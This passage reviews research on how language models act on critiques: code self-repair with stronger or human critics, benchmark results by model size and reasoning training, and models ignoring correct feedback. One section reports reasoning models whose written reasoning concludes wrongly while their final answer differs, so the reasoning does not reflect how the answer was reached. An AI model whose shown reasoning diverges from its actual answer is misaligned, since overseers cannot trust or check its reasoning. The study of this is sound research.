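If inaccurate critiques hold models back, the same reviser should do better with a better critic. Olausson, Inala and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, where a model writes a program and runs it against tests. If the program fails, a critic reads the error message and writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the first model uses to repair the program. In self-repair, the same model is also the critic. The researchers kept the reviser the same and used a stronger model as the critic.

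Code Llama, a small open model, received critiques from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received critiques from GPT-4. In every pairing, the weaker model solved more problems than it had with its own critiques. It also solved more than it did by writing the same number of fresh programs, which self-repair alone often failed to do. On APPS, a collection of programming problems ranging from introductory exercises to competition questions, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 had gained almost nothing from their own critiques. They were evidently better at revising than at diagnosing errors. The stronger critics may also have worked out parts of the solution that the weaker models couldn't have found, so better diagnosis may not explain the whole gain.

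No stronger model was available to critique GPT-4's programs, so the researchers recruited 16 people. For each of 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, two participants each wrote a critique, and GPT-4 wrote two more. GPT-4 then generated 25 repairs from each critique, without being told whether a person had written it, and the researchers counted how many repairs passed all the tests.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's critiques | With human critiques |
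|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Overall, human critiques multiplied the success rate by 1.58. The factor was larger on harder problems and reached four on competition problems, although, judging from the averages, only 6 of the 40 programs were for those.

To find out why, the researchers read all 160 critiques. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People suggested large changes to the program slightly more often (23 critiques against 18) and sometimes said they were unsure (7 against none). Only two of the human critiques included a block of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying programs that people had written for it.

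Olausson and colleagues attribute the human advantage to all three differences, but accuracy looks like the main one. Critiques that seemed correct suggested a large change about equally often, in 29% of cases for humans and 27% for GPT-4. But 91% of the human critiques seemed correct, compared with 60% of GPT-4's, a ratio of 1.52. If only correct critiques led to repairs, and all correct critiques worked equally well, this gap would explain nearly all of the 1.58-fold human advantage. Neither assumption is quite true, since models sometimes succeed despite a bad critique, but the two ratios are close enough to be suggestive.

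### Human and model critics in 2025 and 2026

The version of GPT-4 used in that study is now very old. Newer comparisons use much stronger critics, but none has people and a model criticise the same drafts for the same reviser and then judges the revisions with independent tests, as that study did. They suggest that most of what a good model critic writes is now correct. Models still differ from people in which problems they raise, which affects what gets fixed.

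Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, come closest to the earlier design. They collected human reviewers' comments on proposed changes to real software and turned each comment into a test that the original code fails and the corrected code passes. Four AI tools then reviewed the same changes, and a coding agent, Claude Code, revised the code using each tool's comments. The lowest pass rate was 20.1%, with comments from Codex, and the highest was 32.1%, with comments from Claude Code itself. Comments from at least one of the four tools led to a pass on 41.5% of the tests.

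The agent passed 100% with the human comments, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of human critics, because the researchers had discarded every comment that the agent could not turn into a passing revision. Of the 481 comments with working tests, 234 remained, so human comments led to a pass about 49% of the time. The 49% isn't directly comparable with the tools' scores either, since the tools were tested only on those 234. Still, the gap between human comments and the tools is clearly not 100% versus 32%.

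The human reviewers also had the same advantage as DeFacto's annotators, because their own comments defined success. In one case, a programmer had stored column names in a field with a 200-character limit. The human reviewer recommended a field type with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem, but suggested either raising the limit to 400 characters to match another field or documenting it. The revision based on that suggestion failed because the test checks for the unlimited type.

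More often the tools wrote about something else. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful. That is much better than GPT-4, whose critiques Olausson and colleagues found obviously wrong 40% of the time, though they applied a different standard.

Critics can only help with errors they notice, and reviewing tools still miss many. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests whether these tools find known defects in changes to real projects. The strongest found about a third, and one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. There is no human score for comparison. The defects all came to light only after the faulty changes had become part of the project, so anyone who reviewed those changes at the time missed them too.

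Developers seem to find human suggestions much more convincing than AI ones. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. These rates measure what developers accepted, not how well a model could revise from the comments. The AI reviewers also suggested far more changes, 88,011 against 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. A reviewer who comments only when sure will have a higher adoption rate than one who comments on everything.

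The form of the AI comments does not explain why developers rejected so many of them. On human-written code, 87.7% of AI comments identified a weakness and suggested a correction without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments. The evidence from DeFacto suggests that this combination of explanation and instruction is the most useful kind of critique. Human reviewers more often asked programmers why they had done something, which makes sense when there might be a good reason, and more often referred them to other parts of the project.

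Model critics also write too much outside software. In *GoodPoint* (2026), which concerns reviews of scientific papers, human reviewers made an average of 5.7 separate points and GPT-5.2 made 20.7. Participants complained that some of the model feedback, particularly from small models, was too general to act on. Two models trained for the task made 4.2 and 5.7 points. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) compares human and model feedback on fiction. People commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, while models commented more on style and on what to add or remove. Models were also less likely than people to report that a story had no problems. A critic that nearly always finds something wrong will produce some false critiques, which can damage a good draft.

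Training can make a critic more useful. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a method that rewards a critic according to the quality of the revisions its critiques lead to. In tasks from summarization to mathematics, these critiques led to better revisions than critiques from critics trained by standard methods. The method doesn't require deciding in advance what a good critique looks like, but the critic's quality is limited by how well the revisions are judged.

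In at least one recent experiment, models did as well without people's written critiques as with them. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked 411 finance professionals to compare AI-written briefings about companies. For each question, the professionals chose the best of three drafts and wrote what would improve it. A model then revised the drafts using a digest of these critiques. In a second condition, it saw only the drafts and which one had won the vote, and had to infer what needed to improve.

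Another 100 professionals rated the results without knowing which was which. They scored both kinds of revision significantly higher than the original drafts and about equal to each other. Revisions from the written critiques added more of the substance that finance professionals look for, while revisions from the votes were better at cutting irrelevant material.

The experts still contributed to the second method, because their votes determined which draft the model learned from, and the losing drafts served as extra material. Their written critiques were very short. The suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and about a third were blank or at most five words long. A model that can already work out what a finance professional would want gains little from a five-word comment. Longer critiques might have put the first method ahead, but the professionals had less than five minutes for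 each question.

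## Model size and reasoning training

A critique that helps one model can be useless to another. Early researchers attributed this mainly to model size and held that only large models could use critiques. The claim comes from two 2022 experiments on OpenAI models, and later researchers drew stronger conclusions from both than the results support.

### Removing a word

In 2022, before using critiques to improve summaries, Scheurer and colleagues tested which models could act on a critique at all. They generated sentences containing several insults and told each model to remove one, two or three of them and change nothing else. For example, a model had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". A revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched a prepared target.

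The experiments covered four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and four of InstructGPT, a version trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes, so the sizes are estimates.

| Parameters | GPT-3, exact matches | InstructGPT, exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

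Researchers concluded in one study that only the largest models accurately revise their outputs. The 175-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller ones, but it still failed more than 60% of the time, so "accurately" overstates the result. The researchers tested no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the improvement could start anywhere in that range. Scheurer and colleagues reported almost the same figures in 2023.

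The scoring was very strict. In the example above, the target was "such a nice person and an idiot", which drops a comma that the instruction did not mention. A model that removed the insult but kept the comma would have failed, so small models may have understood the request more often than the table suggests. The request was hardly a critique in the usual sense, since it named the words to delete and the model had nothing to diagnose. Much of the difficulty was probably in copying the rest of an odd sentence exactly.

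Instruction training does not explain the result, because InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 at the two larger sizes.

After this test, the researchers used only the largest models, so their work on summaries shows how well a large model of that time used critiques, but not whether a smaller one would have done worse. In one of the 2022 examples, the draft summarized a Reddit post by a woman wondering whether to ask "her committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The critique called for, among other changes, dropping "committed" and adding that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had already denied it while drunk, and that he had lied before. The chosen revision made all of these changes. A direct revision kept "committed" and added only that the woman was torn. Across the test posts, the chosen revisions addressed at least one point of the critique 72.0%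 of the time, compared with 15.0% for direct revisions.

Two of the researchers wrote those critiques themselves. For the 2023 paper, they paid annotators to write critiques identifying the single most important shortcoming of each summary. The model's revision fixed that shortcoming 49.6% of the time when it had the critique and 30.8% without it. (Choosing the best of five revisions gave the 57.4% mentioned earlier.) The effect on overall quality was smaller. Human judges preferred the revision to the draft 63.9% of the time when the model had the critique and 59.4% when it did not.

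Annotators who wrote a summary from scratch covered the critique's main point 74.0% of the time, much more often than the model that had the critique in its prompt. As in DeFacto, the comparison slightly favors the annotators, because the same person wrote the critique and the summary.

### Large models revising their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability that they had trained on human examples of critiques and revisions. Each model wrote, criticised and revised its own summaries. OpenAI had pre-trained the models on different data, so the researchers ranked them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by number of parameters. Revision clearly improved the more capable models' summaries, but improved the less capable models' summaries little or not at all.

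Direct revisions, like revisions based on critiques, helped only the more capable models. The weak models seem to have been poor at improving a summary with or without a critique. The result therefore resembles the word-removal result but isn't specific evidence about how well models read critiques. Each model also worked from its own critiques, so a weak reviser always had a weak critic, and nobody tested a small model with a large model's critiques.

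"Little or nothing" may also overstate how well the small models revise. After each revision, the model scored both versions for flaws and could fall back on the draft based on those scores. Without that option, small models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques.

Critiques added surprisingly little even for the best model. As the section on testing described, they beat direct revision only when the model picked its best critique, and picking the best direct revision looked stronger. One likely reason is that a model's critique of its own work contains no outside information. It can help by spelling out a problem but can also send the revision in the wrong direction. Picking the best critique removes some of the bad ones, but picking the best revision is more direct because the choice is based on the summary itself. None of this applies to a critique from a person or a stronger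 model, which may contain something the reviser could not have worked out. The researchers acknowledge that the results were noisy.

### Fifty billion parameters

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RL4F* that models smaller than roughly 50 billion parameters cannot understand and act on a written critique. They therefore used GPT-3 as their reviser, much as Scheurer and colleagues had settled on the largest models a year earlier. *RL4F* cites Saunders and colleagues, among others, for the claim, but Saunders and colleagues plotted their results against loss, which gives no threshold in parameters. The belief that small models can't revise discourages people from running experiments that could refute it.

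The threshold of 50 billion parameters is wrong as a general rule. The 11-billion-parameter editor that Liu and colleagues trained usually followed its instructions. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), code models of 1 to 3 billion parameters improved only when they received the results of running their programs. In the planted-error experiment of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model used critiques almost as well as a larger one, relative to the errors each missed on its own.

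Better evidence comes from experiments that hold the draft and the critique fixed and change only the reviser. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang et al.) gave several models the same drafts and asked each to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. Each model could revise up to eight times, with exact feedback after every attempt. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases when it started from its own drafts and 84.6% when it started from those of Qwen3 14B, a model nearly twice its size. Qwen succeeded in 17.1% of cases with Llama's drafts and 15.8% with its own. Llama's advantage can't have come from better first drafts, since it did even better with Qwen's.

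The full set of tasks also included rules about which words must appear and how long sentences may be. Averaged over these, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B managed 72.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus, a much newer commercial model, 69.0%. The researchers conclude that revising ability does not follow a simple ordering by size. That is true across families, but within Qwen3 their own figures rise at every step:

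| Qwen3 model | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.4% |
| 4B | 32.4% |
| 8B | 38.1% |
| 14B | 43.2% |
| 32B | 56.0% |

Larger models do better, other things being equal, but the difference between two developers' models can easily outweigh the effect of size. Among the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0%.

Some of the difference between model families comes from what developers do after pre-training. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both barely shortened a text when asked to cut words. Instruction training largely fixed this in Llama. In Qwen, it led to fewer edits in the wrong direction but more revisions that left the length unchanged. Instruction training can therefore help or do very little depending on how it is done, so InstructGPT's failure to beat GPT-3 in 2022 is weak evidence about instruction training in general.

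A small reviser can also look worse than it is because its critic is small. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained one model to write critiques and another to revise drafts accordingly. With 8 billion parameters each, the pair generally failed to improve drafts and often made them worse. A pair with 70 billion each improved drafts from both small and large models on nearly every measure. Since the critic and reviser changed size together, the result does not show whether the small critic, the small reviser, or both caused the failures.

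*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the sizes of the critic and the reviser independently, pairing coding models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in every combination. The 7-billion-parameter critic often made the programs worse, while the 32-billion-parameter critic consistently improved them, raising the success rate by half in the best case. Critics weaker than the reviser usually made the programs worse.

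That seems to conflict with the finding of Yang, Harris and colleagues that a small reviser does more damage than a small critic. But their experiment included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and a reviser can presumably be too small to use any critique. Once a reviser is large enough to use critiques, their quality may matter more.

### Revising with and without guidance

*RefineBench* tests 34 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 hard problems, ranging from mathematics to law essays. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In the unguided version, the model may revise its answer up to four times without feedback. In the guided version, the model is told before each revision which requirements its answer has not met.

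When models revised without guidance, none ended more than 2.6 points above its first draft, and several ended below it. Most models improved far more with guidance. The table shows the percentage of problems that selected models passed.

| Model | First draft | After one guided revision | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 1B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 3B | 0.9 | 9.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
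| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 45.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 20.9 | 63.0 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 16.0 | 44.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 |

Among the Llama models, results improved with size only up to 70 billion parameters, though that improvement made the size claim plausible. The 1-billion version could not use the guidance, and the 8-billion version passed less than half as often as the 70-billion version. The 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one, and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, with 30 billion parameters, easily beat both.

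Task skill probably explains part of the pattern. A model that can't do the mathematics won't be able to correct a step when told it is wrong. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so the guidance may reduce this problem by giving away some of the answer, but the smallest models still failed.

The grading is also imperfect. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% of the checklist items compared. Each problem has about ten items, so a pass rate of 98% is possible only if GPT-4.1 rarely rejects a good answer. Its mistakes are therefore more likely to inflate the highest scores than to lower them.

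In another test, the model received the whole checklist but no indication of which requirements its answer had missed. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, versus 4.6% without the checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, versus 31.3%. Much of the benefit of guidance therefore comes from specifying what the answer should contain. Identifying the requirements that were still missing raised each model's score by roughly another 20 points.

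Skill at writing first drafts is related to skill at using critiques, but they are not the same. In the table, Claude Opus 4.1 started almost 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished ahead of it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference directly on newer models by comparing Pass@5, the chance of success in five independent attempts, with Seq@5, the chance of success in five attempts with feedback after each failure. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both measures include an unaided first attempt.

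Feedback can shrink or widen the differences between models. On a test of following complicated instructions, feedback reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 33.3 points to 6.7. On HumanEval Pro, a set of coding tasks, it increased the gap from 10.8 points to 51.7. Yen and colleagues simulated a buyer who tries out models on ten of the coding tasks and then uses the winner with feedback on new ones. The winner solved 70.8% of the new tasks when the buyer chose by independent attempts, and 96.8% when the buyer chose by a short trial with feedback. The difference is very large, but the exact figures could easily change because the coding comparison involved only four models and 40 tasks.

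### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Although much of that reasoning consists of checking and correcting earlier steps, the training does not necessarily make models better at using critiques. *RefineBench* includes both an ordinary and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, called Instruct and Thinking in the table, and the reasoning version did worse. One guided revision fixed 34% of its failed drafts, compared with 53% for the ordinary version, and the reasoning version was still 12 points behind after four revisions. GPT-5, a reasoning model, also finished well behind the older, non-reasoning GPT-4.1.

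These comparisons are probably misleading, because the researchers limited each response to 10,000 tokens, and a long chain of reasoning can use up the limit before the answer is complete. The scores suggest that this happened. After four guided revisions, GPT-5 passed 79.0% of the problems, and its answers met 81.1% of the requirements on average. The problems it passed account for 79.0 of those 81.1 points, so its answers to the 21.0% it failed met only about 10% of the requirements. GPT-4.1's failed answers met about half. An answer that neglects one criticism should still meet most of the requirements, so one that meets almost none is probably cut off or blank. The two Qwen models differ in the same way, with failed answers meeting 21% of the requirements for the reasoning version and 66% for the ordinary one.

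The token limit is a less convincing explanation for the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. It passed 59.3% of problems after guidance, compared with 69.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, and its failed answers still met 43% of the requirements. Training it to imitate R1's reasoning may have made it a little worse at following comments. But R1 itself reached 91.4%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 98.2%. Reasoning training therefore doesn't prevent a model from using a critique well, but the benchmark gives no good evidence that it helps.

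More reasoning does seem to improve the answers themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned for longer in the unguided version, its answers scored higher, but repeated revision still added little. The section on wrong critiques covers how reasoning models respond when someone wrongly insists they have made a mistake.

### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning models notice mistakes. GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a solution with an arithmetic error in it, such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers placed this text at the start of another model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and had the model continue. They then checked the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately, using problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

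Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters openly corrected the error in less than 6% of GSM8K cases. In 55–78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but its final answer was $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, recovered within its reasoning much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. Whether a model corrects itself openly seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

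Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction. They considered whether the models had memorised the answers, but the effect persisted on new problems that had never been public. They also considered whether the models were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again, but the effect persisted when they hid the question, and when they made the answer begin with the words "Based on my thinking above". Hiding the question does not completely rule out a fresh solution, because the reasoning may contain enough of the problem for the model to solve it again.

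They then looked for the difference inside the models. For each question $q$, they took the average internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, while it wrote a correct answer after faulty reasoning, $h_{\text{faulty}}(q)$, and after sound reasoning, $h_{\text{sound}}(q)$. The average difference over a set of questions $Q$ is a vector,

$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl(h_{\text{faulty}}(q) - h_{\text{sound}}(q)\bigr).$$

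Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. So the models don't always use their full ability to detect errors.

These models correct their own errors much less often than planted ones. When the 8-billion-parameter R1 model solved GSM8K problems normally, its reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of them. The researchers report a recovery rate of 1.9%, but that is a share of all problems. The model recovered on about 11% of the problems where its reasoning went wrong. That is far below the rate for planted errors, though the two kinds of error are not equally hard to correct. The researchers planted errors in all the problems, most of which these models can solve, whereas natural errors occur on problems that a model finds difficult.

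Recovering from a planted error and using a critique require different abilities. To recover from a planted error, a model has to notice the mistake without any indication in the prompt that one exists. When a critique has already identified the problem, the model has to understand the comment and carry it out. A model that scores well on planted errors could even use critiques poorly, since a model that silently overrides the text in front of it might also override a comment it should follow.

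Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error presented as someone else's but missed the same error when it appeared to be their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted many more corrections. A critique may help partly in the same way, by interrupting the model before it builds on its mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) supports this for four open models, which moved away from wrong lines of reasoning when researchers inserted an expression of low confidence. Yet even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

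Reasoning models can also reject good advice. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted part of a stronger model's correct solution into a model's reasoning. Most models improved by 20–50% on coding problems, but they often failed to benefit on mathematics problems. Sometimes the inserted text already contained the right answer, and the model rejected it and reached a wrong one.

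## Critiques that are ignored or only partly applied

A model can receive a correct critique and still repeat the draft's main flaw in its revision. In an example from Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline questions about anything else. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model argued that it does not. The critique was that it should have declined to answer. In four revisions, the model kept arguing the point and changed only the side job it recommended, such as painting at live events or pet portraits.

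Sometimes the model applies only part of the critique. For example, given a critique of both errors in the meeting plan described earlier, it might lengthen Ronald's meeting but leave Nancy's partly outside her free hours.

A model can also say it has understood a critique and then fail to apply it. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The model answered 1/4, assuming that these points form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. According to the critique, the boundary consists of slanted lines, the perpendicular bisectors of the segments from the centre to the corners. (Each of these lines cuts one quarter of the rectangle in half, so the right answer is 1/2.) When asked whether it had updated its understanding, the model said yes and described the bisectors correctly. But in its next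 attempt, it described the region as a square with sides half as long as the rectangle's shorter side, and again answered 1/4. A square of that size would give 1/4 only if the rectangle were also a square.

### How often revisions miss the critique

Yen and colleagues collected 14 examples of unhelpful revisions by hand and used them to write instructions for a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The judge compared 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them, in two coding benchmarks, one on following complicated instructions, and one on applying specialist knowledge. It rated 44% of the revisions as applying all of the feedback, 34% as applying some of it, and 22% as applying none. Revisions rated as applying none almost never passed.

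The chance that a model ignores a critique the first time is probably lower than 22%, because the sample overrepresents tasks that the models repeatedly failed. The models had up to five attempts at each task and stopped when they succeeded, so a task solved at the first revision contributed one revision to the sample, while a task never solved contributed four.

Some of the unmet requests were also minor. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused, but the grading rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason. The model reworded its refusal in each revision but still cited the team instead of the user's gender.

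In coding tasks, an automated check can detect the most basic failure, which is resubmitting the code unchanged. Qwen3 Coder Flash did this in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Yen and colleagues also measured how many of the requirements that a first attempt had failed were met in the best later attempt, using five models on 30 specialist-knowledge tasks each. With critiques from a critic that could see the grading rubric, the models repaired 73.8% of the failed requirements. Critiques from a critic that could not see the rubric did no better than fresh attempts with no feedback (36.8% and 36.5%). Critiques based on the rubric therefore doubled the repair rate, but left about a quarter of the failed requirements unmet. Because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7,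 solved only 50% of tasks after five attempts.

### Ten rounds with a critic who knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues tried to make the critiques as good as possible, so that any remaining failures would mostly come from the reviser. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered a question, received a critique if it was wrong, and tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. Models did not revise correct answers, so accuracy could not fall.

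The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024), other mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA), two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU and MMLU Pro), two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and five-digit multiplication in both base 10 and base 16.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the main critiques. It was given the full history of attempts and the right answer, and for five of the tasks it was also given a worked solution. It was told to identify the faulty steps or explain how to reach the right answer without revealing it, and the researchers masked any answer it revealed anyway. For comparison, they also tested a bare notice that the answer was wrong, and critiques that the reviser wrote itself after being given the right answer. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher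 than with the bare notice.

Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the researchers call the target accuracy, the score a model would get if it made full use of every critique it received. The target is lower where the critiques were faulty. After ten rounds, the best models were still 3–8 points below the target on GPQA and 15–25 points below it on AIME. AIME has only 30 questions, so its gap is roughly five to seven questions.

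The models did worst on base-16 multiplication, where none scored above 20%. The critiques for this task gave the intermediate products and left out only the final sum, so a model that used them had little to do except add. However, the critic was not fully reliable at base-16 arithmetic, and some of its comments may have misled the models.

To find out why questions remained unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning.

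| Task | Model did not use a good critique | Critique was faulty | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The critic had access to worked solutions for AIME and GPQA but only the final answers for TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, which probably explains why faulty critiques were more common on the last two.

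Jiang and colleagues call the first category "feedback resistance". o4-mini's instructions defined it only as a failure to incorporate feedback properly, so it also covers a model that tried and could not, even though the name suggests unwillingness. *ReCrit* takes nearly the opposite view and treats answers that stay wrong after criticism as a limit of the model's ability. But the critiques in *ReCrit* only challenge, question or support an answer and contain no information about the problem, so a model that stays wrong after "are you sure?" has not ignored any advice. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to.

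The paper's own example of resistance is also unconvincing. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The critique told it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, but gave no facts about any other crop. The model answered wheat again. Accounts of the period usually start with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong and the model's answer right.

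Multiple-choice questions provide good evidence that models fail to use feedback. GPQA and MMLU have four options per question, and MMLU Pro has at most ten. A model that tried a new option each time would find the right one within ten attempts, even if it knew nothing about the subject. If a question is still unsolved after ten rounds, the model must have repeated a wrong option or given a reply with no valid option. Jiang and colleagues found that models often stuck to one or two options throughout.

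### Explanations that the researchers tested

The explanation that Jiang and colleagues favour is confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the model's estimated probability of giving answer $i$. If the model always gives the same answer, $H$ is 0. If it gives two answers equally often, $H$ is about 0.69. They compared this with the improvement rate,

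$$\frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{initial accuracy}}{1 - \text{initial accuracy}},$$

which here equals the fix rate, because no right answer could become wrong. The rate rose from nearly zero at the lowest entropies to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher ones. The researchers concluded that confident models resist correction.

That conclusion may be too strong. By the paper's definition, the model produces the 50 answers after seeing the critique. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times with the critique in view will almost certainly give it again in the next round, so low entropy is partly another description of the resistance. The researchers also measured confidence before any critique, using the average probability that Llama 4 Scout assigned to each token of its first answer. This measure predicted whether the first answer was right but predicted improvement poorly. The two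 measures also differ in ways other than timing, so the comparison doesn't rule out confidence as a cause.

Other explanations did worse:

- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3's accuracy on PopQA before and after critiques showed no consistent relation to how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages about the question's subject.
- **Length of the calculation.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the six-digit problems were harder to begin with.
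- **Unusually difficult questions.** On GPQA, at least one of the three Llama models failed 29 questions, but only 2 of those defeated all three. On AIME the overlap was larger, at 5 of 14.

Making the models' answers more random in each round hardly helped to break the pattern. Sampling 25 answers, discarding those that had already failed, and picking one of the rest worked better. Accuracy rose on all four tasks tested but still fell short of the target.

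### Tests on newer models

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the one in *Feedback Friction*, but with newer models. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models attempted hard mathematics, visual puzzles, general reasoning and competitive programming, with written feedback from a teacher over several rounds. All four models improved less than the researchers had hoped, and the larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones. According to a check, the teacher gave away the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

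Yen and colleagues also found that gains level off when five models revised their work on the specialist-knowledge tasks using critiques informed by the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain at the first revision, and Opus 4.7 made 33%. On the fifth attempt, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved about one more task out of 30, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6 Max solved no additional tasks.

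These results seem to contradict *RefineBench*, where the best models passed nearly every problem after four guided revisions. The results probably differ because the guidance in *RefineBench* often gave away much of the content, whereas the critic in *Feedback Friction* had to withhold the answer. How often models appear to ignore critiques therefore depends heavily on how much the critiques leave them to work out.

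*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests learning over several turns without critiques. Its results concern models' failure to notice their own errors, which is a separate problem from ignoring a critique. Models had to work out a secret three-digit code by proposing codes and checking them against hidden rules. The only replies were "pass" or "fail" for a proposed code, and nothing told a model that its conclusion about a rule was wrong. Once a model had drawn a wrong conclusion, it usually kept it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 91.67% of first errors persisted, and in 71.87% of cases the model never returned to the rule in question.

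### Critiques with several points

Longer critiques are harder to apply in full. Chen and colleagues found that the more bugs a critique covered, the less often the revised program passed its tests. They had trained the reviser, a version of CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, on 44 tasks with human critiques and repairs. A sample of 50 human critiques covered an average of 1.8 bugs each.

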